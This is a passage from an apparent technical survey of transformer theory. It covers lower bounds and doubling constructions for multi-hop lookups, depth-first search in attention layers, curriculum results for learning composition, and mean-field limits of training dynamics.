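The product of heads, width and precision is roughly the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to one position. With one layer, this product must grow at least linearly with n. The two-layer induction circuit works with one head per layer, constant width, and precision that grows in proportion to log n.

The argument fails for two layers because composition prevents Alice from computing her part of the sums in advance. A previous-token head writes eᵢ into the stream at the position of fᵢ, so the second layer's keys at Alice's positions depend on Bob's number.

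The bound is weak for layers of ordinary size. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers can deliver 65,536 bits to a position. Even if C were 1, the argument would rule out such a layer only for sequences longer than about 130,000 tokens. The argument therefore does not explain why the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues gained so little from a few hundred tokens of context.

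The bound has to include precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) points out that a softmax layer with unlimited precision could encode the whole input in the digits of its output, and a large enough feed-forward layer could then compute any function of that input.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, instead remove the feed-forward layer and count only heads. They prove that one layer with k heads cannot do k + 1 hops, whatever its width and precision. The simplest case of their argument has one head that must detect whether two bits x and y differ. The head's preference for "same" over "different" is a fraction s/d with d positive. Each token adds its own term to s, so s(x, y) = c + a(x) + b(y), and

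s(0, 0) − s(0, 1) − s(1, 0) + s(1, 1) = 0

A correct head would need s to be at least zero for equal bits and negative for different ones, which would make this sum positive. For k heads, multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial in which each term depends on at most k tokens. By the same cancellation, k heads can't detect whether k + 1 bits have an odd sum. Rajaraman and colleagues encode this problem as a chain of lookups. For ordinary (one-hop) induction, their result shows only that at least one head is needed, so the communication bound is still needed.

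### Four hops in four layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow a chain of k hops in far fewer than k layers. Each layer can join two known jumps into one twice as long, whereas following one hop per layer would take about k layers.

In their version of the task, each hop goes from a token to its latest earlier occurrence and then one place to the right. Hops therefore always lead backwards, and the list must give the last link of the chain first. Take the pairs D–E, C–D, B–C and A–B, followed by the query A:

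D E C D B C A B A

Starting from the final A, four hops lead to B, C, D and E in turn. The table shows what each layer adds at the positions on this path. Each number is a pointer to a position, and the token at that position is in brackets.

| Position | Token | Layer 1: previous token | Layer 2: one hop | Layer 3: two hops | Layer 4: four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | E | D | none | none | none |
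| 4 | D | C | 2 (E) | none | none |
| 6 | C | B | 4 (D) | 2 (E) | none |
| 8 | B | A | 6 (C) | 4 (D) | none |
| 9 | A | B | 8 (B) | 6 (C) | 2 (E) |

The first two layers form an induction circuit, except that the induction head copies the position it finds as well as the token. In layer 3, position 9 uses its pointer as a query, attends to position 8 and copies the pointer stored there, which leads to position 6. In the same layer, position 6 follows its own pointer to position 4 and copies a pointer to position 2. In layer 4, position 9 attends to position 6 and copies its pointer to position 2, which completes four hops. Layer 2 composes through keys, while layers 3 and 4 compose through queries and values.

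The theorem covers any number of hops k and any alphabet no larger than the sequence length N. It states that a causally masked transformer can do k hops with

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each layer has one head, the width is constant, and the precision is of order log N. By this formula, 16 hops take six layers and 1,024 hops take twelve.

The published proof contains an error. Besides the doubled pointers in the table, it builds a second pointer from the binary digits of k and returns that one, but the recursion for this pointer adds jumps of half the required length. The returned pointer therefore makes only two hops when k is 3 or 4. When k is a power of two, the theorem still holds because the doubled pointer makes exactly k hops. For other values, rounding the logarithm up instead of down repairs the construction and adds one layer. The higher layer count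 also fits the paper's experiments, in which trained models with four, five and six layers did well on up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively.

The width is small partly because Sanford and colleagues allow any computation at a single position without counting its size, including the functions that produce queries, keys and values. This makes their lower bounds stronger, but their constructions may need large feed-forward layers in an actual transformer.

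### Whether fewer layers could be enough

Sanford and colleagues show that k hops need about log k layers if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. Nobody has proved this bound without extra assumptions. The conjecture is about massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines, each with memory much smaller than the input, alternate between local computation and rounds of messages. It states that such machines need at least on the order of log N rounds to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes.

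The proof connects this problem to lookups in two steps:

1. A limited number of message rounds can simulate each transformer layer. A shallow transformer therefore gives a fast parallel algorithm.
2. Sanford and colleagues encode a graph with k edges so that two hops move one step along a cycle. After k hops, or k/2 steps, the walk is back at its start if the graph consists of two cycles of k/2 nodes, and halfway round if it is one cycle of k nodes.

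Each edge takes nine tokens. Hops only lead backwards, so the list of k edges has to appear k/2 times for the next edge to be available at every step of the walk. The sequence is therefore about 4.5k² tokens long, so k can be at most of order √N for a sequence of N tokens.

The resulting bound applies when k is even and proportional to N^ξ for a constant ξ between 0 and ½. If the conjecture holds and the number of heads times the width is at most of order k^(1−ε) for some constant ε between 0 and 1, the depth must be at least of order log k. This bound matches the construction's depth up to a constant factor but does not give an exact minimum for any particular k.

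*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a depth bound without relying on an unproven conjecture, but for a harder task. Each lookup takes two inputs, the previous result and an extra number that appears only at the end of the sequence. The causal mask hides these numbers from earlier positions, so those positions cannot combine lookups in advance. For L such lookups, L + 1 layers of small size are enough, while L layers fail if the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)). Without a causal mask, the number of layers needed grows only as log L.

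This result matters mainly in the limit of long sequences. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so even for a million tokens the theorem rules out only models in which the product is at most 1.06, and every actual transformer has a larger product than that.

A model can also replace depth with chain of thought, writing intermediate results as extra tokens. One layer can do k hops by writing k tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that it needs at least that many unless the product of heads, width and precision is at least of order N/k⁶. Sixteen hops therefore take 16 extra tokens in one layer, but none in a six-layer model that uses doubling.

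### Searching a graph

In a chain of lookups, each step has only one possible continuation, while depth-first search also has to choose between branches. The search moves from the current node to an unvisited child. If there is none, it goes back to the node it came from. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), the model receives a list of directed edges and a target, and writes each node it visits as a token.

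Ma and Sojoudi first adapt the Alice-and-Bob argument to a single step of the search. The input is a list of M edges and a query node with exactly one outgoing edge, and the model must output the node that edge leads to. Alice encodes one bit in the endpoint of each edge, and Bob picks an edge by changing its starting node to the query node. The product of heads, width and precision in a single layer must therefore be at least of order M. A dense graph with N nodes has on the order of N² edges, so the bound becomes order N².

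With two layers, a product of order N log N is enough for the whole search. In the construction, the first layer copies the preceding token, so the position of each edge's endpoint also holds its starting node. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that leave the current node, gives their endpoints a high score and cancels the score of any node the search has already visited.
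- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one.

The model therefore moves forward whenever it can and goes back otherwise. For 1,000 nodes, N² is a million and N log₂ N is about 10,000, ignoring constants. The width has to be large because the model must distinguish 2^N possible sets of visited nodes, which takes at least N bits.

Additional layers let the search look ahead. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with k layers, for any k ≥ 3, that checks whether an unvisited child leads to the target within a fixed number of steps. Counting the move to the child, the look-ahead is

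1 + 2^(k − 3)

Of the k layers, the first two collect each node's neighbours, the next k − 3 each double the distance, and the last chooses the move. Three layers look two steps ahead, six look nine and ten look 129. Unlike most language models, this construction has no causal mask.

A longer look-ahead does not guarantee an efficient search. With six layers, the look-ahead gives no guidance if the target is ten steps away, so the model uses ordinary depth-first search. If several children pass the test, the model picks the one with the lowest label, even if another is closer to the target, so the path it finds may be longer than necessary.

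The second layer reduces only the amount of information that a single layer has to deliver to one position. The comparison between N² and N log N also does not concern parameter count or running time. Both models have matrices with on the order of N² entries, and on a dense graph both must read about N² tokens. All these results concern what a transformer can represent, not whether gradient descent finds the constructions.

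### Whether language models use more depth for more hops

With doubling, going from two hops to ten adds only two or three layers. A model that did one hop per layer would need eight more. Either change is small compared with the 28 to 40 layers of many language models, so it could be hard to detect.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change using short stories about family relations. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had two to ten hops, and the pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters. The team applied each model's output layer to its intermediate vectors, a method called the logit lens, to see at which layer the correct answer appeared.

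In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easier stories than on harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and answered poorly overall. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and then restored individual vectors from the original story. In longer stories, information about that relation generally moved to other positions in earlier layers. This test used at most 30 stories per setting. It also did not require correct answers, so a model could have passed information along without combining it properly.

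The evidence was clearer after finetuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, especially in larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. When they made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, and the answers appeared at about the same depth for all story lengths. Modeling ordinary language may therefore leave fewer layers free for long chains.

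These findings partly disagree with earlier work by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, who found no increase in depth use on harder problems. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty less precisely.

Even when a model answers correctly, its layers may not follow the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measured the layer at which each entity in a chain first becomes readable from the model's vectors. At the last token of four-hop questions that Llama3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate entity only at about layer 19. If each layer performed one hop, the intermediate entity would become readable before the answer. Some of the answers might come from direct associations between the question and the answer,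 which would need no chain.

*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) changed depth directly by letting pretrained models skip or repeat layers, and found that harder inputs generally needed more executed layers. This suggests that extra computation can help, but not that an ordinary pass through the model adapts to the problem. The difficulty levels also came from the datasets, not from a count of hops.

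Having enough layers does not ensure that a model learns to use them for lookups. A 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested two-hop questions in which the model had to follow a link from one person to another and then give a birth year stated in the text. Most models scored near the 33% expected from guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, did better. They reached about 50% but lost most of this advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Three layers are enough to represent two hops, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain the low scores.

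## How gradient descent learns a chain of lookups

Even when a network has enough layers to perform a chain of lookups, gradient descent may not find weights that perform it. Whether it does depends heavily on the training data. If the data contain only long chains and their final answers, the gradient provides almost no usable information. Adding shorter chains or intermediate answers to the data lets the network learn one part at a time.

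### Chains of stored and given links

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove both claims for a task they call k-fold composition. It uses 2k permutations of the numbers 1 to N. Half of them, π₁ to πₖ, stay the same in every sequence but never appear in the input, so the network has to store them in its weights. The other half, σ₁ to σₖ, appear in the context and change from sequence to sequence. Given a starting number x, the network must output

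σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … ))

Each hop therefore consists of a stored link followed by a link from the context. Suppose π₁ turns 1 into 2, σ₁ turns 2 into 3, π₂ turns 3 into 1 and σ₂ turns 1 into 4. Starting from 1, the first hop gives 3 and the second gives 4. Language can require a similar mixture of stored and in-context information. A model given "John plays quarterback" and "The football game is on Sunday" can work out when John plays only if it has already stored the fact that quarterbacks play football.

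The context has k blocks of N tokens. Token (i, j) contains the block number i, the number j and the value σᵢ(j). A chain can start in any block, and after block k it continues with block 1.

Each token contains both ends of a link, so the network needs no previous-token head, and log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for the doubling construction when k is a power of two. In the first layer, position (i, j) attends to position (i, πᵢ(j)) and copies the value there, which is the result of one hop. Each later layer doubles the length of the jump.

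### Five stages to sixteen hops

Wang and colleagues' curriculum follows this construction. In stage ℓ, every training example requires 2^(ℓ−1) hops. Each stage consists of one gradient step on the merged key-query matrix of layer ℓ, followed by one on that layer's readout matrix, which turns the layer's result into a prediction. Reaching 16 hops takes five stages and ten gradient steps.

| Stage and layer | Hops in the examples | Where position (i, j) learns to attend |
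|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | block i, at the number πᵢ(j) |
| 2 | 2 | block i + 1, at the result of one hop from j |
| 3 | 4 | block i + 2, at the result of two hops |
| 4 | 8 | block i + 4, at the result of four hops |
| 5 | 16 | block i + 8, at the result of eight hops |

All the key-query matrices start at zero, so attention is uniform. The readout matrices start as weak versions of the correct ones, with a small strength β₀. In the first stage, the network would do better if it attended to a token whose value is the answer, σᵢ(πᵢ(j)). Each block contains exactly one such token. In block i it is always at πᵢ(j), but in every other block its place is random, because that block's permutation has nothing to do with the answer. Averaged over sequences, the other blocks cancel, and the gradient step changes the attention scores within block i by an amount proportional to

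1 − 1/N at the correct position, and −1/N at every other position

With N = 5, the correct position gains 0.8 units and the other four lose 0.2 each. With a large learning rate, this difference is enough to give the correct position nearly all of the attention. The step on the readout matrix then makes the predictions confident.

Later stages work in much the same way, but use the jumps from the previous layer in place of the values σᵢ(j). By stage 5, layer 4 has stored the result of eight hops at every position. The token that completes a 16-hop chain is always eight blocks further on, at the number reached after the first eight hops, so the gradient again favours that token. When Wang and colleagues ran the procedure with N = 5, the loss on each chain length fell to zero after the corresponding stage.

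### Guarantees for a curriculum and for mixed data

The theorem for the curriculum covers finite training sets, unlike most of the earlier results. It assumes that k is a power of two, that the learning rate is sufficiently large, and that each stage uses at least on the order of k⁴N⁶ sequences, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the trained network assigns the correct answer a probability close to one for every input and every chain length 1, 2, 4, …, k. Errors from one layer carry over to the next, but the proof shows that they add up only in proportion to depth.

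Doubling k multiplies the required number of sequences by about 16. For k = 16 and N = 5, the bound is around a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. In principle, on the order of kN log N examples, or about 130, contain enough information to identify the stored permutations. The bound is far above the information-theoretic minimum, but it is polynomial in k and N.

A second theorem gives the same guarantee without a schedule. Every sequence comes with the answers for all chain lengths, and the network trains on the sum of their losses. While layer 1 is untrained, it adds the same uninformative average at every position, so layer 2 receives no information that distinguishes positions, and its gradient is approximately zero. The same holds for the layers above. The layers therefore still learn in order of difficulty, even though the data arrive in no particular order. The first gradient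 step trains layer 1, the second trains layer 2, and so on, and a final step trains the readout matrices.

Learning from long chains alone is much harder. Wang and colleagues prove this for statistical query learners, which receive averages over the data instead of individual examples, each average with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent is roughly a learner of this kind. If all the examples have k hops, such a learner needs at least N^(ck) queries or an error no larger than N^(−ck), for some constant c > 0. Since an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, either the number of examples or the running time must grow exponentially with k. Long chains are hard because partial knowledge hardly improves the answers. Suppose a model has three of the five entries right in every stored permutation and otherwise makes no mistakes. It answers 60% of one-hop questions correctly, but only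 20.001% of 16-hop questions, where guessing gives 20%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer encoder, with feed-forward layers, layer normalization and the Adam optimizer, on four-fold composition. It learned the task from 100,000 examples, split equally among one, two and four hops. A second network, trained only on four-hop examples, failed to learn it. This is a single small experiment, but the transformer had none of the theorem's simplifications.

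Those simplifications are substantial. Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices and show that if these matrices started at zero, their average gradient would also be zero. Training everything from zero would therefore need another source of signal. Each layer also has its own readout for one chain length, so the designer decides in advance which layer learns which jump. When k is not a power of two, Wang and colleagues expect a similar result for a wider network that stores jumps of every length, but they do not prove it.

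### Stacked heads that form one after another

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained all the weights together and assigned no role to any layer. Each input interleaved the pairs of four separate chains and ended with the first symbol of each chain as a query. The symbols were fresh random vectors. The network had to output every later symbol in each chain in one version of the task, and only the last symbol in the other.

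Muşat calls the first version an implicit curriculum. It closely resembles the mixed data of Wang and colleagues, because every target includes the answers for shorter chains. For each version, Muşat trained 64 networks with one to eight layers.

- When the target was only the last symbol, all 64 networks failed on chains of just three hops. Their final loss stayed above 0.7, where always answering zero gives 1.
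- When the target included the intermediate symbols, Muşat used chains of five hops. In every run, the loss fell below 0.5 for the first symbol before the second, for the second before the third, and so on. Later symbols also needed more layers.

Extra layers therefore did not make up for missing intermediate answers. But each run lasted only 10,000 steps, so much longer training might still succeed.

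Muşat then followed individual heads in a network with 24 layers and one head per layer, trained on four-hop chains with intermediate answers. The network learned slowly for more than half of training. An induction circuit then formed abruptly in layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first symbol. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began to use this circuit's output to retrieve the second symbol. A head in layer 23 then retrieved the third, and much later a head in layer 24 formed and retrieved the fourth. Muşat suggests that the last head took longer because the existing circuit had to change more before the head could use it.

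This order fits the idea that each intermediate answer gives the next head a gradient as soon as the previous heads work. But the evidence comes from one network, and Muşat does not derive equations for the training dynamics.

Muşat worked out the circuits of three 12-layer networks trained on three-hop chains. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough. In one network, a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11. In all three, the first useful head linked the two symbols of each pair, as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The rest of the circuit differed considerably between networks.

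To check these descriptions, Muşat replaced the networks' attention weights with idealized patterns, and the mean squared error stayed below 0.05. Removing any one connection after the first head then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, while removing the first head's connection raised it to no more than 0.1. The test probably understates the first head's importance, because that head mainly helps later heads find the right positions, which the idealized patterns had already fixed.

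### Learning depth-first search from written steps

A network can also write each intermediate result as a token, so it only has to learn one step at a time. Ma and Sojoudi use this format to prove that gradient flow can train their two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search.

All the training graphs have the same shape. The smallest has seven nodes and the edges 6→5, 5→4, 4→1, 1→2 and 1→3. The search starts at node 6 and looks for node 7. No edge leads there, so the search visits every node it can reach and then returns to the start:

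6 5 4 1 2 1 3 1 4 5 6

The training loss covers only the middle six moves, 1 2 1 3 1 4. These include going forward, going back, and choosing between two children. Larger training graphs can have more children below node 1. Ma and Sojoudi average the loss over all ways of relabelling the nodes, so no label has a special role.

They fix the first layer, which copies the preceding token, and the second layer's value and output matrices. Training changes only four N × N matrices, which set the attention scores of the forward head and the backtracking head. Because the labels are interchangeable in the data, if each matrix starts with one number along the diagonal, for matching nodes, and another number everywhere else, it keeps that form throughout training. Eight numbers therefore describe all four matrices, which have 1,024 entries in total when N = 16. Musat and colleagues used the same kind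 of symmetry argument for block-list tasks.

If t is the training time multiplied by the learning rate, the scores for the next node eventually grow as follows, up to constants:

| Candidate for the next node | Score |
|---|---|
| unvisited child | 2 log t |
| node to which the search should backtrack | log t |
| any other node | bounded |

An unvisited child therefore leads the backtracking node by log t. When no unvisited child remains, the backtracking node leads all the others by the same margin. In either case, the probability of a wrong move falls as 1/t.

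The exception is a return to the starting node, which the six training moves never include. The score for this move grows only as (1 − 1/N) log t, so the error falls more slowly, as t^(−(N−1)/N). The theorem gives this slower rate as a bound for every directed graph with N nodes, including graphs with cycles and dead ends, and for every valid unfinished search. It does not cover graphs with more nodes than the training graphs.

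The training loss cannot reach zero because a node may have several unvisited children, each a valid next move, while the training trace contains only one. In the seven-node graph, the choice between nodes 2 and 3 adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. Ma and Sojoudi therefore measure generalization by the total probability the model assigns to all valid moves.

The starting weights also have to be small, and in two of the four matrices the diagonal entries must start slightly larger than the others. If all the entries start equal, the gradient is discontinuous at the starting point, and under one common convention the backtracking head never becomes active.

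Ma and Sojoudi tested the theory on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs, and the scores and errors changed at nearly the predicted rates. The full matrices, trained on 128 random relabellings per step, moved far from the eight-number form early on but later returned to it. Training pulled the weights back towards the symmetric solution in this case, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

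The hardest test states were nodes with an unvisited child and an edge back to the node the search came from. That previous node receives a score from both heads, so it competes more strongly with the unvisited child. The network classified these states correctly only from about t = 20,000, compared with about t = 40 for all other test states. The training graphs contain no such two-way connections.

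### Paths through a tree with one layer

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a simpler search if it also writes out every step. The input lists the edges of a tree, its root and a goal node at the bottom. In the backward task, the model writes the path from the goal up to the root. Every node has only one parent, so each step is a single lookup, without the choices and dead ends of depth-first search.

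One layer is enough here partly because Yang and colleagues put the parent and child of each edge in the same token, so the attention head can match the child and immediately read off the parent. Ma and Sojoudi put them in separate tokens, so their first layer has to bring them together.

In the forward task, the model must produce the path from the root down to the goal. A node can have several children, so the model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then writes it again in reverse. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks the current direction and switches it at the root. This takes 2m steps for a path with m edges.

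Yang and colleagues train the heads' merged key-query matrices together, starting from zero. The training data are perfect binary trees of a fixed depth m with random labels, and the node vectors are orthonormal. With the other quantities held fixed, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε in about 1/ε steps for the backward task and 1/ε^(3/2) for the forward task, up to logarithmic factors. The forward theorem also needs large trees and a small learning rate. The fixed value matrices already let one head output only nodes and the other only directions, so part of the specialization that Yang and colleagues describe as learned is built in before training. Training still has to teach each head where to attend.

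The trained model also works on trees of other shapes, as long as their labels come from the same set. Suppose the model is trained on the backward task with 31-node trees and four-edge paths. Once the training loss is small enough, the theorem bounds the test loss on a 31-node tree with an eight-edge path at about 11 times the training loss. This bound accounts for the model's own mistakes, because at test time each step uses the steps the model has already written. During training, each step starts from the correct earlier steps, so a long path provides a series of separate one-step examples.

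### Two hops after general pretraining

Ordinary text mixes easy and hard lookups in uncontrolled proportions. The birth-year questions in the 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* test whether models trained on such text learn to combine two lookups. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more each introduce another person who was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the model is asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

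After training on one trillion tokens of filtered web text, some of it rewritten by language models, all the models, including several recurrent designs, were within five points of that rate, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers. Changing the wording, asking about facts other than birth years, and using networks that combined attention with recurrent layers did not make the answers reliable.

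Every model scored at least 99% on a single lookup, where five sentences stated five birth years and the models had to give one of them. The transformers still scored at least 99.5% with 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, so their weakness is in combining the lookups.

*Physics of Language Models* recommends adding two-hop examples early in pretraining. The recommendation is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose networks needed both short and long chains, but none of the runs tested it. The experiment also didn't measure how often the web text required two-hop lookups, so the models may have seen too few examples or failed to learn from the ones they saw.

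Not all language models score this low. In 2024, Muşat gave large language models interleaved chains of assignments such as b = a and asked for the value of one variable, without letting them write out intermediate steps. The models answered almost perfectly on chains of up to five assignments. Both their training and the form of the questions differed from those in the birth-year test, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

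## Training dynamics with infinitely many heads, dimensions or layers

Most of the proofs so far make training tractable by reducing a transformer to a few trainable numbers. Another approach is to study an infinitely large transformer. A small network trains differently in every run because its initial weights are random, but these differences average out as the network grows. In the limit, training follows deterministic equations for a few summary quantities, such as the average product of two positions' residual-stream vectors.

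### Frozen and learning attention

Training dynamics in the limit depend on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a layer adds the outputs of H heads and divides by √H. If all the heads move in a helpful direction, each needs to change by only about 1/√H to change the layer's output by a fixed amount. With infinitely many heads, each head therefore keeps its random initial attention pattern, and the network behaves like a linear model. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

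If the layer divides by H instead, each head has to change by a fixed amount, however many heads there are. This is the mean-field regime, in which attention patterns can be learned. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lazy regime is mathematically simpler but rules out learning new features. The lazy regime therefore cannot describe how a circuit forms.

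### The size of the attention scores

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, looked for scalings that let attention learn as a transformer grows. They increased the dimension d of each head's queries and keys, the number of heads H, and the number of layers L. Their attention scores are

score = q · k / d^a,  with a between ½ and 1

Transformers usually have a = ½, which means dividing the scores by √d. A random query and a random key with components of about size one have a dot product of around √d, so the initial scores are about one. But training aligns keys with queries, and the aligned part of the dot product grows in proportion to d. For example, if training adds half of the query vector to the key, the dot product increases by about d/2.

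| d | a | Random part of the score | Learned part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | ½ | 1 | 4 |
| 1,024 | ½ | 1 | 16 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.5 |

As d grows with a = 1, the learned part stays the same but the random part disappears. Bordelon and colleagues show that, under stochastic gradient descent, one cannot keep both parts by leaving a at ½ and shrinking the updates to keys and queries. The gradients then diverge with d after two or more steps, so a stable limit with infinite d requires a = 1.

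### Dynamical mean field theory

Bordelon and colleagues derive the limiting equations using dynamical mean field theory, which replaces many interacting units with a single typical unit that responds to random noise and to averages over all the units. These averages must match the typical unit's behaviour, so the two must be solved for together.

For one component of the key at position i after t training steps, the equation has the form

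kᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) + Σ C(i, j; t, t′) qⱼ(t′)

where the sum runs over positions j, earlier steps t′ and training examples. The first term is Gaussian noise from the random initial weights. The second is what training has added. The derivative of a dot product with respect to the key is the query, so each step adds multiples of queries to the key. The coefficients C are deterministic and depend on the training data and the averages. Queries follow a similar equation.

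When d is infinite and a = 1, the attention score is the average of kᵢqⱼ over all components. This average is zero at first because the keys and queries are independent, and it becomes nonzero as the second term grows.

### When heads become identical

The noise differs between heads, but in this limit the scores depend only on averages, which are the same for every head in a layer. All the heads in a layer therefore have the same attention pattern throughout training, so together they can do no more than a single head. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images, the variance of attention between heads fell roughly as 1/d² with a = 1 but did not fall with a = ½.

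An induction circuit is still possible under this collapse, since it needs only one attention pattern per layer. But the collapse rules out the solution in which each first-layer head copies a different parent, as well as the depth-first search in which one second-layer head moves forward and another backtracks.

The result holds for a fixed number of training steps as d goes to infinity. In a finite model, the small initial differences between heads have time to grow, so heads that start nearly alike can still specialize.

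If the number of heads grows instead while d stays fixed, each score is a sum over a limited number of components, so the noise does not average out and different heads can learn different patterns. Hron and colleagues had already described such a distribution of attention patterns in untrained networks, and Bordelon and colleagues show that it persists during training. Each head follows its own random path, but the heads' combined effect on the residual stream is deterministic.

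In this limit no single head has a noticeable effect, so a later head can only use the combined output of many earlier heads. For an induction circuit to form, some fixed fraction of the first-layer heads would have to attend to the previous token.

Experiments with two-layer vision transformers and d = 4 support the infinite-head limit. More heads reduced both the loss and the variation between random starts. Bordelon and colleagues approximated the limit with the average output of their widest networks. Early in training, the squared distance between a network's output and this average fell as 1/H, but later in training it fell more slowly with H.

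### Infinite depth

As the number of layers L grows, each layer's output has to shrink so that the residual stream does not become too large. Bordelon and colleagues multiply each layer's output by L^(−b), with b between ½ and 1. At the start of training, these outputs point in random directions, so their sum is of order √L · L^(−b).

With b = ½, this sum stays at about one for any depth. The weights inside each layer then barely need to change, because many tiny changes add up across the layers. In the limit these weights are frozen, although the residual stream still learns. If d is infinite as well, the attention scores start at zero and stay there. Attention then only takes plain averages, so no induction circuit can form.

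With b = 1, the weights inside the layers do learn, but the initial random contribution vanishes as depth grows. For 64 layers, it is about one eighth as large as with b = ½. The network therefore has less structure to start from, and in the CIFAR-5M experiments, deeper networks learned more slowly at first. After one pass through the data, the similarities between inputs in the residual stream were nearly the same in deeper and shallower networks.

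Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on C4, a collection of web text, with b = 1. The base model had four layers, eight heads and d = 8, and training lasted 10,000 steps. The effect of enlarging it depended on what they increased:

- More heads lowered the loss with either scaling of the scores, slightly more with a = ½.
- A larger d helped much more with a = ½ than with a = 1.
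- More layers made little difference.

The second result fits the prediction that heads become redundant when a = 1. However, the models were trained with Adam, for which Bordelon and colleagues have only approximate scaling arguments. The better setting, a = ½, also has no stable infinite-d limit under stochastic gradient descent, so the equations for the stable limit do not describe the models that performed best.

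### Heads as a probability distribution

A layer with infinitely many heads can also be described by a probability distribution ρ over the weights θ of a single head. The layer's output for a token x is then an average over this distribution:

output(x) = ∫ head(x; θ) dρ(θ)

With H heads, the distribution ρ assigns each head a probability of 1/H. During training, each head moves through the space of possible weights according to its own gradient, which changes ρ.

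Barboni and colleagues use a separate distribution ρₛ at each depth s, which runs continuously from 0 to 1. Tokens move through the network according to

dx/ds = ∫ head(x; θ) dρₛ(θ)

Barboni and colleagues study a model with no causal mask, a fixed key matrix and an additional trainable bias in the query. They prove that if the initial value matrices are bounded, gradient flow has exactly one solution, so training is well defined even with infinitely many heads and layers.

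Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, use the same distribution of heads at every depth, which corresponds to repeating one layer. They calculate how far a model with H heads is from the limit. If the heads are independent draws from ρ, the typical error in a token's path through the network is at most of order

√(log H) / √H

Using 10,000 heads instead of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of about seven. But the theorem covers only a forward pass with independently drawn heads. During training, heads affect one another's gradients, so they are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the theorem does not bound the error that builds up.

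### Conditions for reaching a global minimum

For a single attention layer, Liu and Herty prove that training converges exponentially fast to the global minimum of a regularized loss from any starting distribution with finite variance and entropy. Training includes a penalty on large weights and random noise, which is equivalent to an entropy term that keeps the heads spread out. The theorem assumes a loss that is convex in the layer's output and a log-Sobolev inequality, a technical condition that prevents the noisy dynamics from getting stuck.

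The proof works because the output is linear in ρ. If one distribution of heads gives an output of 2 and another gives 4, an equal mixture gives 3. With a convex loss, the mixture's loss is at most the average of the two losses, so there are no poor local minima in the space of distributions.

This argument fails when layers are composed. Suppose a fraction f₁ of the heads in one layer and a fraction f₂ in the next have learned their parts of a circuit, and the circuit's output is f₁f₂. If the target is 1, the squared-error loss is (1 − f₁f₂)², which is 1 when both fractions are zero and 0 when both are one. Halfway between, at f₁ = f₂ = ½, the loss is 0.56, which is more than the endpoint average of 0.5, so the loss is not convex.

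The log-Sobolev condition also limits what we can conclude from the theorem about heads with different roles. Liu and Herty point out that a strong enough penalty on large weights guarantees the condition. But such a penalty also gives the final distribution of heads a single peak, so the heads cannot separate into distinct groups.

For deep models, both papers prove convergence only when the loss is already small at the start. Barboni and colleagues' condition is

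L₀ < C λ₀³ / n³

where L₀ is the initial loss, n is the number of training examples, and C depends on the size of the initial weights. The number λ₀ measures how well small changes to the value matrices can correct the model's errors on every token independently. It is positive for almost any finite set of distinct token sequences if the initial queries are varied enough. For a given λ₀, doubling the number of examples reduces the permitted initial loss by a factor of eight.

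If the condition holds, the loss falls exponentially to zero. However, the distribution of heads stays close to its starting point in the proof, and changes to the value matrices alone guarantee the decrease. The theorem therefore does not require heads to learn which tokens to attend to. Liu and Herty describe global convergence for deep transformers as an open problem.

### A phase transition in the amount of data

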